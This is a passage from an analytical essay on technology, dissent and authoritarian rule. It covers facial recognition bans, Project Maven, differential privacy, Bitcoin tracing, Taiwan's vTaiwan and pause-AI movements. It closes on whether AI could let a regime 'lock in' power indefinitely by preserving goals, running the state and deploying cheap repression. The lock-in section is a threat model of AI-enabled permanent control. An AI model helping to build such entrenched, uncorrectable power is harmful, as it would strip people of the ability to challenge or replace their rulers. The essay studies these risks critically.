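Legislators can forbid agencies to buy a technology. In 2019 San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition, but the *Washington Post* found in 2024 that officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. President Joe Biden restricted the US government's use of commercial spyware in 2023, and officials later suspended an immigration agency's contract with the spyware company Paragon to review it. The Trump administration revived the contract in 2025. Such limits work better if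 they also cover borrowed technology, and they last only as long as a majority supports them. They also have to cover older technology, because Sania and colleagues find that the features that enable authoritarian practices don't depend on highly accurate or advanced AI. Rules for only the most powerful models would therefore miss much of the problem.

### Project Maven and its successors

Engineers can sometimes stop their own company's work for a government. Google's share of Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone footage programme, was initially worth about $9 million, though internal emails anticipated far more. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition against the project, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

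The protest changed Google's policy for seven years, but the Maven programme carried on without the company. Palantir, a data analysis firm, became a main supplier, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Supporters of Maven had argued that a boycott would only leave American soldiers with worse tools.

Google's engineers had leverage in 2018 because they were hard to replace and could easily find other jobs. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. Staff have the most influence when their employer needs them more than it needs the customer. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government may retaliate even when a company's chief executive is the one who refuses.

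Companies can also train their models to refuse harmful requests. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, call on the leading AI companies to do more to stop repressive governments from using their technology against people abroad. Anthropic's abuse cases suggest that refusals slow such governments more than they stop them. Strict rules can also hurt the people they are meant to protect, because a model can't check who is asking. If it refuses to explain how phone tracking works, it refuses journalists as well as stalkers.

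### The Oxford proposal

In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Barez, Friend and colleagues want machine learning researchers to spend more time on three kinds of technical protection for the public: privacy, AI systems whose decisions people can inspect, and tools that help users resist surveillance.

One of the privacy methods they name is *differential privacy*, which adds randomness so that results reveal little about any one person. A procedure has this property, with privacy loss *ε*, if

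*P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)*

for every person and every possible result, and the same holds with the two sides swapped. An old survey trick shows how it works. Each person secretly tosses a coin before answering whether she went to a protest. On heads she tells the truth, and on tails she tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A protester says yes three quarters of the time and anyone else a quarter of the time, so one answer can shift the odds by a factor of at most 3 (*ε* ≈ 1.1). The researcher can still estimate the total. If 40% say yes, about 30% went, because 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4.

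This works only if whoever collects the data wants to protect people. It could help a statistics office, a phone company or a charity that surveys refugees. A security service wants the names, so it will not use the coin toss.

Being able to inspect an AI system is of little use to people who can't challenge its decisions. If software flags someone for benefit fraud, an explanation could help her win an appeal. It would not have helped the people whom police in Xinjiang sent to internment camps after their data platform flagged them, because they had nowhere to appeal. Better explanations could still help officials in a democracy notice that a system is faulty or biased before they start to rely on it.

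People can use privacy tools without the state's cooperation, but the state can respond to them. In 2020 researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, which makes tiny changes to photos so that facial recognition systems learn the wrong features. Evani Radiya-Dixit, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed the following year that whoever collects the photos can wait for a better model and run it on the same photos. People can't retract the photos they have already posted, so such a defence must also withstand every later attack.

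Barez and colleagues identify four gaps that slow progress in the field. First, almost nobody measures how often safeguards are in use. Second, problems such as protecting privacy in very large models without making them less useful remain unsolved. Third, public agencies almost never get AI systems with the safeguards switched on. Fourth, authoritarian governments already have so much more power than their opponents that even small improvements in defence matter. Fawkes is a counterexample to this last point, because a small improvement that the state can easily undo may give people false confidence. The third gap looks easiest to close, since a parliament could require safeguards in everything the government buys.

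### Who can afford to be safe

Good defences can be cheap per user, just as good attacks are cheap per target, because one investment can cover many people. Signal estimated in 2023 that it would soon cost about $50 million a year to run, but each extra user adds very little to that cost and pays nothing. Proving that a software library can't crash costs the same whether one phone uses it or a billion. Protesters benefit most when they use the same software as everyone else, because banks and governments then pay for much of their protection. Defences that a movement has to provide for itself, such as satellite terminals, lawyers and secure servers, favour groups with rich supporters, and those groups don't always have the best cause.

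Anthropic expects AI to help both attackers and defenders, because the improvements that make a model better at fixing vulnerabilities also make it better at exploiting them. It notes that most earlier security tools, including fuzzers, ended up helping defenders more. Anthropic sells AI to defenders, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but those earlier tools did mostly help defenders.

Whether it holds this time depends on how many flaws people actually fix. Suppose a phone's software has *n* flaws that could let spyware in. If a state finds each with probability *a*, and the manufacturer independently finds and fixes each with probability *d*, the state's chance of having at least one way in is

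*1 − (1 − a × (1 − d))ⁿ*

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and for each one the state has a 10% chance of finding it and the defenders have a 90% chance of finding and fixing it. The state then has a 63% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defenders missed. If AI raises the state's rate to 50% and the defenders' to 99%, that chance falls to 39%. But if the defenders reach only 95%, it rises to 92%. In practice, both sides tend to find the same easy flaws first, which helps the defenders.

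AI gives movements much less help against informers and metadata analysis. A proof about software can't show whether a new member works for the police, and a state can use AI to search years of phone records for people who meet repeatedly.

Better software also benefits people unevenly. On a phone that no longer gets updates, *d* is zero for every newly found flaw, and a state with a good model is almost certain to break in. Many people in poor countries have such phones. Whoever infects one that belongs to a member of a 200-person group chat can read what the other 199 members write there, even if those members have new phones.

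## Proposals for a different social order and what became of them

A movement that keeps its phones secure and its organisers out of prison may still have no workable plan for what comes next. Several movements have written down plans for a new order, so we can compare the promises with the results. Most of the plans are clearer about who should lose power than about who would settle disputes afterwards or whom the new order would leave out.

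### The Luddites and Captain Swing

The Luddites began smashing machinery in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Those in Nottinghamshire were stocking knitters, and they objected to employers who paid less than the agreed rates, hired people without an apprenticeship, or sold "cut-ups", cheap stockings that were sewn together from pieces of wide cloth and soon came apart. They did not oppose machines in general, and worked on knitting frames of a type more than two hundred years old. In January 1812 a declaration from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest" claimed that a royal charter entitled knitters to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, objected to a new machine because it did their job. In one letter they demanded a law against "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality".

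The knitters wanted an order in which craftsmen and employers agreed prices and standards and the law enforced them. They also sought this peacefully, through a bill to regulate the trade that the House of Commons passed in 1812 but the Lords rejected. The bill would have done little for workers without an apprenticeship, who found jobs only because employers broke the rules, or for customers who could afford only cheap cut-up stockings. The government sent about 12,000 troops, made frame-breaking punishable by death and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Some Nottingham employers raised pay for a while. Attacks recurred until 1816, but employers kept using the machines.

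The next revolt over machinery was much larger. Before farmers bought threshing machines, labourers beat the grain out of the husks by hand, which could provide half their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. From August 1830, rural crowds burned barns and broke machines, and threatening letters arrived signed by a mythical "Captain Swing". The labourers mostly wanted higher wages and winter work, and few had a plan for who should govern.

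In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) counted more than 3,000 incidents of unrest in 45 counties. They used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to work out which parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of those parishes, compared with 13.6% of the others. Farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine, which would hide some of the effect, so they used heavy clay soil as an instrument. Clay suits wheat, the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably. With this method they again found that machines caused unrest, but the estimated effect rose from about 0.4 extra riots per machine to more than six. The larger figure is hard to take literally because newspaper advertisements covered only some of the machines, so each one in the data may stand for several. Wheat districts may also have differed in other ways that made labourers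 angry.

Machines led to more riots where landowners had enclosed the common land that labourers once used. There were fewer riots near manufacturing towns, probably because people who lost their winter work could find another job there.

The army suppressed the revolt, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out only 19. But the rioters may have achieved more than the Luddites. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that the adoption of new technology and the number of patents grew more slowly for decades in areas where people had rioted. The abstract of the published version omits this finding, so the finding is weaker evidence than the rest.

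#### Did the riots bring the vote?

In 1832 Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which took seats from nearly empty boroughs, gave them to growing cities and counties, and let more property holders vote. The bill had passed its crucial Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, then called an election that became a referendum on it. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, compared 244 English constituencies and found that candidates who favoured reform gained more seats where there had been more Swing riots within 10 kilometres. By the simplest estimate, the riots accounted for about half of these gains. Other methods gave estimates two to five times as large, and the highest implies that reformers would have lost seats without the riots.

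The same economists later studied how members of Parliament voted in March 1831. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) found that peaceful campaigning and mass support influenced members' votes. Urban violence also had some influence, but rural violence did not. This is consistent with their earlier finding, since riots may change how a frightened shopkeeper votes without changing how his member of Parliament votes. Together, the two studies suggest that the riots helped to pass a reform that others had designed and promoted peacefully.

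The rioters gained nothing directly from the reform. The share of the English population who could vote rose from 2–3% to 4–6%, but farm labourers still could not. Grey's party, the Whigs, wanted to bring "respectable" property owners into politics, and had put down the riots with its opponents' support.

### Crypto-anarchism and Bitcoin

Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, predicted in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* that people would use encryption to talk, trade and sign contracts without ever learning each other's names, and that governments would lose much of their ability to tax and regulate. He wrote the manifesto in mid-1988 and read it out in September 1992 at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, a group of programmers who wanted to protect privacy with code. May admitted that the technology would also create "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion", but thought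 it would spread anyway. In 1993, he wrote that some cypherpunks believed strong encryption might make the state collapse fairly abruptly.

Eric Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, published in March 1993, makes a more modest case than May's. Hughes wanted people to be able to choose what they reveal, as they can when they buy a magazine with cash. He did not expect governments or companies to grant this, so, he wrote, "Cypherpunks write code". But he thought privacy would become widespread only as part of a social contract, an idea that May's vision has little room for.

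In May's order, the people who write the software and own the money would have most of the power. A bad reputation would replace a court judgment. That could work between people who trade regularly with each other, but it would not help someone who loses everything to a fraudster she will never deal with again. People who depend on pensions, schools or hospitals would lose out if the state could no longer tax.

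#### What the code delivered

Much of what the cypherpunks wanted to build exists. Strong encryption spread around the world despite the export controls of the 1990s. In the mid-1990s, May wrote proudly in *Cyphernomicon* that he had foreseen anonymous email and reputation-based systems. But he was wrong about tax, because governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collected about 34% of economic output in taxes in 2023, a larger share than when he wrote the manifesto.

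Bitcoin, which started in 2009, came closest to the money that May and Hughes had imagined. No bank runs it. Each coin belongs to an address, and the owner spends it by signing with a private key. Computers called miners compete to add transactions to the *blockchain*, a ledger that anyone can read. From 2011, the online market Silk Road took payment in bitcoin, mostly for illegal drugs. It held buyers' money until they confirmed that the goods had arrived, and buyers rated sellers, much as May had predicted.

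The public ledger turned out to be very useful to the police. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) showed that everyone can watch the money move, although names are hidden. Suppose someone pays 5 bitcoins by combining 2 from one address with 3 from another. This takes both private keys, so the same person probably controls both addresses. The researchers used this reasoning repeatedly to group addresses into clusters, then bought goods and made deposits to find out which clusters belonged to which businesses. They linked 1.6 million public keys to services that included Silk Road and a large currency exchange, according to UC San Diego. CoinDesk (2013) describes how an investigator can follow coins from Silk Road to such an exchange, which a court can order to hand over the customer's name. This research changed how police investigated online crime, according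 to The Record's *Tracing cryptocurrency*.

The FBI shut down Silk Road in October 2013. Larger markets replaced it, including the Russian-language Hydra, which had about 17 million customer accounts when German police seized its servers in 2022. Tracing therefore makes these markets risky but does not end them. Dissidents have also benefited from bitcoin. Alexei Navalny's organisation in Russia, for example, collected donations in it.

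Makarov and Schoar (2022) conclude that large players still dominate Bitcoin. Fortune (2021) reported from the same research that, at the end of 2020, about 1,000 people held some 3 million of the 8.5 million bitcoins owned by individuals, and the top 10% of miners controlled 90% of the mining capacity. The true concentration of ownership is probably higher, because one person can own many addresses. When the exchange Mt. Gox lost hundreds of thousands of its customers' bitcoins in 2014, the customers went to a Japanese bankruptcy court and waited ten years for repayments in cryptocurrency.

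#### When the mathematics came into doubt

Bitcoin signatures rely on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so anyone who broke that curve could spend other people's coins. On 3 December 2026, a day after US agencies urged a faster move to new encryption, Bitcoin's price fell by almost 14% before recovering slightly (The Korea Times, *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment*, 2026). Two days later it was below $42,000, its lowest since January 2024 (Cabral, *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow*, 2026), and had lost two thirds of its value since its record of more than $126,000 in October 2025.

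Most of that fall came before the warning. The price had been sliding since a $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance in October, and investors also expected higher interest rates. But an analyst at the investment firm CoinShares attributed much of the selling on 3 December to fears about cryptography, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). Some rival currencies gained while bitcoin fell, which fits this explanation. Zcash rose around 30% in a day, though its post-quantum products were still in development, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026).

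A bank that discovered such a weakness could freeze accounts, replace its software and reverse thefts. Nobody can order any of this for Bitcoin, and IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin Hits Two-Year Low* (2026) points to the difficulty of coordinating an upgrade across the whole network. Owners would have to move their coins to new addresses themselves, and those who have died or lost their keys could not. The network would then have to choose between freezing those coins, which would take away property by majority decision, and leaving them for whoever breaks the curve first. The cypherpunks had hoped that mathematics would make such political decisions unnecessary.

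### The network state

Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wants to build new countries instead of weakening old ones. In *The Network State* (2022), he proposes that an online community form around a founder and a shared moral principle. One of his examples is a society that bans sugar. The members build trust, create an economy with its own cryptocurrency and jointly buy land in many places. Once the community is large enough, it seeks diplomatic recognition.

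The founder has a lot of power in this plan, and a member's main protection is the right to leave. Members agree to a "social smart contract" that gives the administrators limited control over their digital lives, while the host country's courts and police still govern the land. The right to leave restrains a founder who needs customers, but it does nothing for neighbours who never joined. Among members, it protects a young programmer with savings much better than a parent with a sick child or somebody whose passport few countries accept.

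No country has recognised a network state. Srinivasan opened the Network School in Malaysia in 2024, but its residents need the Malaysian government's permission to stay. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, tested a similar idea on a larger scale under a 2013 law that let such zones write many of their own rules. The company behind it chose four of the governing council's nine members, and because decisions needed six votes, it could block any of them. An arbitration centre settled commercial disputes. People in the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock feared losing their land, although the company promised not to take it.

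In 2022 the Honduran congress unanimously repealed the law. Próspera kept operating and filed an international claim for almost $11 billion, about two thirds of the national budget. In 2024 the country's supreme court ruled the zones unconstitutional. The investors have a fair complaint, because they had relied on a promise of legal stability. But most Hondurans had no vote in Próspera, and they could have to pay the claim because the congress they elected repealed the law.

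### Digital democracy in Taiwan

*Plurality* (2024), by Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, the economist Glen Weyl and many contributors, proposes technology that helps people who disagree to work together. It rejects both rule by experts with powerful AI and the libertarian hopes of the crypto world. Taiwan has tried more of this kind of collaborative technology than most countries. In March 2014, students occupied its parliament for over three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. A minister then asked civic-minded programmers who had supported the occupation to design a way for the public to discuss new laws, which they called vTaiwan.

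Participants used Polis, a program in which people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to each other, so there is little to gain from insults. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that win support in every group. Supporters and opponents of the ride-hailing company Uber agreed on matters such as insurance and fair competition with taxis. Officials used these points in new regulations, though the dispute with Uber continued until 2019. In a discussion of online alcohol sales, participants suggested that customers collect their orders from convenience stores, where staff could check their age.

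By 2018 vTaiwan had handled 26 issues, and its organisers said that more than 80% had led to some government action. About 200,000 people had taken part, less than 1% of the population. Ministers chose whether to bring a question and whether to follow the answer, and they brought few major questions after 2018. Because the government had no legal duty to respond, vTaiwan depended on officials who wanted it to succeed. People without internet access or free time had less say.

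A later experiment reduced this last problem by inviting people at random. In 2024 the government texted 200,000 phone numbers about fraudulent online advertising. It chose about 450 people from those who volunteered, and they discussed the subject in small online groups. Within months, parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to verify their advertisers. The subject was fairly easy because almost all voters oppose fraud.

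*Plurality* also recommends *quadratic voting*, which lets people show how much they care about an issue. Everyone gets the same number of credits, and the price of *v* votes on one issue is

*v² credits*

Under quadratic voting, one vote costs 1 credit and ten votes cost 100, which discourages people from putting all their credits into a single cause. Voters can get around this by colluding. Suppose two people have 100 credits each and care about different issues. If each votes alone, each issue gets ten votes. If they agree to split their credits evenly between the two issues, each issue gets 2 × √50, or about 14 votes. A disciplined party could do this with thousands of members, and it could gain even more from fake accounts. The method therefore needs reliable identity checks, which a less democratic government could also use to find out how people voted.

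### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agrees with much of *Plurality*. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argued that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. He called this "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or democratic. His examples include air filters and vaccines against pandemics, secure software, and X's Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

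Buterin thinks a world with strong defences needs fewer powerful guardians, so no single group should end up in charge. But somebody has to decide what counts as defensive. Missile defence can encourage its owner to attack by making retaliation less dangerous, and encryption protects kidnappers as well as dissidents. In practice, donors and engineers decide by choosing what to fund and build. Buterin has given away hundreds of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, partly for pandemic research, without needing voters' approval.

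These proposals have had mixed results. In a 2025 study of Community Notes, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that posts were shared about 46% less after a note appeared. But most proposed notes never appear, and many that do come after the post has spread. Formal verification now takes much less effort because of AI, as Buterin hoped, but AI has also cast doubt on the security of the elliptic curves that protect Ethereum.

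Buterin has since added a central control for emergencies. In January 2025 he suggested that governments might need to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new permit every week. Each permit would work for all the chips or none, so the bodies could not shut down a single country's chips. Anyone unwilling to wait could still try to build chips that work without a permit, and the plan relies on major governments to stop them.

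### Movements to pause AI

Other campaigners want to stop the most advanced AI development before an emergency occurs. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, even though he had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. None of the leading companies paused during those six months.

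PauseAI, a protest group founded in the Netherlands in spring 2023, calls for a treaty that would halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show the systems are safe and the public has democratic control over them. An international agency would enforce the treaty. The group's protests have usually been small; about 60 people came to one outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. Far more people, over 100,000, signed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

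Under such a treaty, the United States and China would have most of the power, because they have most of the chips and the strongest companies. Inspectors would have to monitor data centres, and governments would have to decide what to do about a country that refused. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, accept in a 2025 book that enforcement could mean bombing a data centre. A long pause would also harm patients waiting for a treatment that AI might find, and poor countries with no say in the rules.

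Supporters reply that the present course also gives a few people enormous power, and that nobody voted for it. They can point to a pause that worked in 1974, when a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. Researchers complied until a conference agreed on precautions the following year. But there were few laboratories, and hardly any had investors expecting a return. A pause on AI would have to bind companies and armies that expect to lose a great deal if a rival cheats. It would also need inspections that a government could misuse, for example to decide which of its opponents may own powerful computers.

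### When the challengers take over

The sociologist Robert Michels belonged to the German Social Democratic Party, which had hundreds of thousands of members and wanted a more equal society, but was run by a small group of officials. In *Political Parties* (1911), he argued that this happens because so many people can't meet and decide everything together, so they appoint full-time leaders. The leaders learn how to negotiate and run campaigns, and they control the party's newspapers and money. Ordinary members have little time outside their jobs, and many are grateful that someone else does the work. Eventually the leaders care more about protecting the organisation than about its aims. Michels called this the "iron law of oligarchy". He later joined Mussolini's Fascist Party.

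Organizations have a strong tendency to come under the control of a few leaders, but there are exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues studied an American printers' union in which two parties competed for decades and members regularly voted the incumbents out. The printers earned about as much as their leaders and knew one another socially, and many local branches were strong before the national union existed. A defeated leader could return to printing without losing much. Few revolutionary movements have these conditions.

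Iran's revolution created a new dominant group within about three years. Liberals, communists, Islamists, traders and oil workers had all wanted the Shah gone but disagreed about what should replace him. While in exile in France, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini had suggested that clerics would not govern. The first draft of the constitution, published in June 1979, did not include a supreme leader. Khomeini was prepared to accept it, but liberals and leftists insisted that an elected assembly review it first. Clerics won most of the seats, and the assembly put a senior cleric above the president and parliament.

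The new rulers then removed their allies. The liberal prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, resigned in November 1979. Abolhassan Banisadr won the presidency in January 1980 with about three quarters of the vote, and parliament dismissed him in June 1981 with Khomeini's approval. Armed opponents killed dozens of officials that summer, and the state executed thousands of people, including many who had helped to overthrow the Shah. The oil workers had formed their own councils after their strikes cut off the Shah's income, and the government replaced these with ones it could control. Women who had marched against the Shah lost the right to choose what to wear.

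Iranians kept the right to vote, but the Guardian Council decides who may stand, and the supreme leader directly appoints half of its members. In 2021, the council approved seven of the 592 people who registered to run for president.

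## How long an AI-backed order could last

The political order that Khomeini founded in Iran has lasted 47 years, 37 of them since his death. Few autocracies last that long. Some researchers think advanced AI could produce *lock-in*, where a political order stays extremely hard to change for a very long time.

A locked-in order could also be democratic, since democracies already have some rules that later voters cannot change. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. But founders can protect an injustice in the same way. The US constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves.

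### How long autocracies have lasted

In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) traced 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They count a regime as continuous while its leaders come from the same group and follow the same basic rules, so Iran under the last two shahs was one regime and the Islamic Republic is another. The median regime lasted 14 years. For military governments and regimes dominated by one man, the median was 8 years. Individual leaders held office for about seven years on average.

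Autocracy often continues after a dictator falls. Fewer than half of the leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. Unbroken periods of autocracy in a country, under one regime or several, lasted a median of 23 or 28 years, depending on how researchers define democracy.

If a regime has the same chance *h* of falling every year, its chance of lasting *t* years is

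*(1 − h)ᵗ*

and its median life is the number of years after which this chance has dropped to one half.

| Chance of falling each year | Median life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | Almost zero |
| 0.5% | 138 years | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.05% | 1,386 years | 95% | 61% |

If regimes have a 5% risk of falling each year, their median lifespan is about what Geddes and colleagues found. Monarchies, the most durable type, fell at a rate of about 2% a year, and military governments at about 13%. If AI cut a regime's yearly risk to 0.5%, the regime would probably last a century but almost certainly fall within a millennium. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to average about one in 1.4 million a year.

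Real regimes don't all face the same risk of falling. Suppose half have a 10% chance of falling each year and the other half 0.5%. The average risk is about 5% at first, but after 50 years nearly all the survivors are from the durable half. The typical autocracy is therefore a poor guide to how long the most durable ones last, which matters for lock-in. None of the 280 regimes had today's AI, so their record shows how much difference AI would have to make, but not whether it can.

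### The case for lock-in

The economist Bryan Caplan considered the question in a 2008 book chapter, *The Totalitarian Threat*. Totalitarian governments try to control nearly every part of people's lives. Those of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians, but Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power and used the rest to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler who only wants to stay in power could be much milder and provoke less resistance.

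Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years because it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people live fairly normal lives after Mao died. In chapter extracts published on Econlib (2005), Caplan says the founders' successors had lost some of their belief, partly because they could see how people lived in freer and richer countries. A ruler could raise his successors in isolation to keep them loyal, but a country whose leaders know little about the outside world will fall behind its rivals.

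A totalitarian order lasts, then, only if each new leader is as committed as the founder and no outside country tempts or defeats it. Caplan concluded that the main dangers were technology that solves the succession problem and a move towards world government, though he was thinking more of life extension and genetic screening than of AI. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25% if the number falls to one.

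These numbers are guesses. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that anyone who feared for their own future because of his chapter was taking him too seriously. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours also considers such an outcome not particularly likely, because the regime would face serious technical problems and resistance at home and abroad.

In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any mental work people can, could solve the problem of succession. In their view, such AI would make it technically possible to preserve a complicated set of goals and pursue them for millions of years. They don't claim that anyone will do this. Their argument depends on four assumptions.

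**The goals must survive unchanged.** A computer can copy an order's founding rules exactly, whereas human followers reinterpret a dead founder's wishes. Suppose the order stores its rules on nine computers, each with a 1% chance of corrupting its copy in any year. Once a year, the computers compare copies and restore the majority version. The rules are lost only if at least five copies are corrupted in the same year, which would happen about once in 80 million years if the failures are unrelated. An intruder with access to all nine computers is a much bigger danger than random corruption.

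**The AI must follow the goals.** Its developers must solve the *alignment problem*, which is how to make an AI system reliably do what they intend. Even a perfectly preserved rule can be unclear in a new situation, as judges find when they interpret old constitutions. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping copies of an AI that understands what the founders meant. The order could start a fresh copy to decide each hard case, so that the AI's views wouldn't drift over the centuries.

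**The AI must be able to run the state.** If people still have to repair power stations or make chips, their loyalty still matters.

**To last, an AI-backed order would have to face no rival strong enough to overthrow it.** It would have to dominate the world, or the major powers would have to agree to preserve it together. It would also need enough copies in enough places to survive an earthquake or a war.

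If each of these four claims had an independent 80% chance of being true, all four would be true 41% of the time. At 50% each, the figure would be 6%. But the claims are linked, since an AI that could run chip factories would probably also be good at defending them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, believes lock-in is possible, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls it a weak point of his argument about the importance of this century. He admits his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. The 2022 paper is far more thorough, but its arguments are still about machines that nobody has built.

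### What frightened people tell a ruler

Ceauşescu looked shocked when the crowd in Bucharest jeered at him in December 1989. In 1968 he had spoken to tens of thousands of cheering people in the same square. In a 1998 book, the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the underlying problem the *dictator's dilemma*. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him what they think, so he has more reason to feel insecure.

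Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turned this into a simple game. A ruler hears a crowd cheer and doesn't know whether it means it. He can call out his security forces, which is expensive but always keeps him in power, or he can leave them in their barracks. If he leaves them there, the opposition can challenge him, and it wins if he is unpopular. The chance that a ruler who hears cheers really is popular is

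*p / (p + (1 − p) × q)*

where *p* is the chance that he was popular before anyone cheered, and *q* is the chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler out of fear. Suppose *p* is 40%, and the opposition will challenge him if it thinks the chance that he is unpopular is more than 30%.

| | Mild repression | Medium repression | Harsh repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler (*q*) | 20% | 60% | 90% |
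| Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | 77% | 53% | 43% |
| Cost of calling out the forces, as a share of the value of power | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| What the opposition does if the forces stay in | Nothing | Challenges | Challenges |
| What the ruler does | Nothing | Gambles | Calls out the forces |

The harshest ruler knows the least about his own popularity, because cheers have raised his estimate of it only from 40% to 43%. But he already pays his forces, so he calls them out every time and stays in power. The ruler in the middle is in the most danger, because he gambles that the cheers are sincere and survives only 53% of the time. In this example, he can raise his chance of survival to 75% by holding an election and rigging it just enough for a win to convince his opponents.

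This model isn't based on data, and it assumes that security forces always obey. It still gives some support to the argument for lock-in, because AI could make deploying those forces very cheap. A ruler whose drones can disperse any crowd doesn't need to know whether the crowd likes him. Wintrobe's problem is therefore much more serious for a ruler who relies on expensive human soldiers than it would be for one with a reliable robot army.

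#### AI that learns from silence

The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that AI has its own dilemma, because repression leaves less useful information in the data it learns from. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of Yang's paper. Margaret Roberts explains the mechanism in an interview with Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* A system learns to recognise forbidden posts from examples, but frightened people write very few of them. In a crisis, when the ruler needs the system most, people suddenly write what they think, and the system fails because it was not trained on anything similar.

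Yang also found that text from freer countries can make such a system more accurate. This complicates Caplan's argument, because the outside world that threatens a closed regime can also supply the information it lacks. A single world government would not face that threat, but it would also have no outside source of information.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued more broadly in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI needs feedback to correct its mistakes, and that an autocracy has no free press or honest elections to provide it. Suppose two districts contain equally many dissidents, but a police force sends 60% of its officers to one of them because of an old rumour. If each officer finds the same number of dissidents, 60% of the new reports will come from that district. An AI system that learns from the reports will then recommend sending 60% of the officers there again.

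Yang's problem is worst for older AI systems that need thousands of examples, whereas a language model can often recognise a forbidden topic from a description. A careful ruler could also send officers to randomly chosen districts to check his data, or let people complain about local officials, as Chinese censors did. But even better AI can't detect opinions that people haven't formed yet.

A ruler can also survive bad information. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The state took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Mao lost some influence for a few years but stayed in power until he died, and his party still rules China.

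### Errors and disobedient officials

An AI system that looks for opponents will always flag some innocent people and miss some real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If a ruler sets the threshold for suspicion low, he angers the many people his police wrongly punish, but if he sets it high, his real opponents have room to organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect him to alternate between the two, cracking down at sensitive moments and backing off after a public reaction.

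Local officials make the errors worse. Beijing judges them on whether they prevent protests, so they have reason to manipulate the figures. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou used a Covid app to give red codes, which restricted travel, to more than 1,300 people, many of whom wanted to protest about frozen bank savings. The misuse caused national outrage, and the authorities punished five officials.

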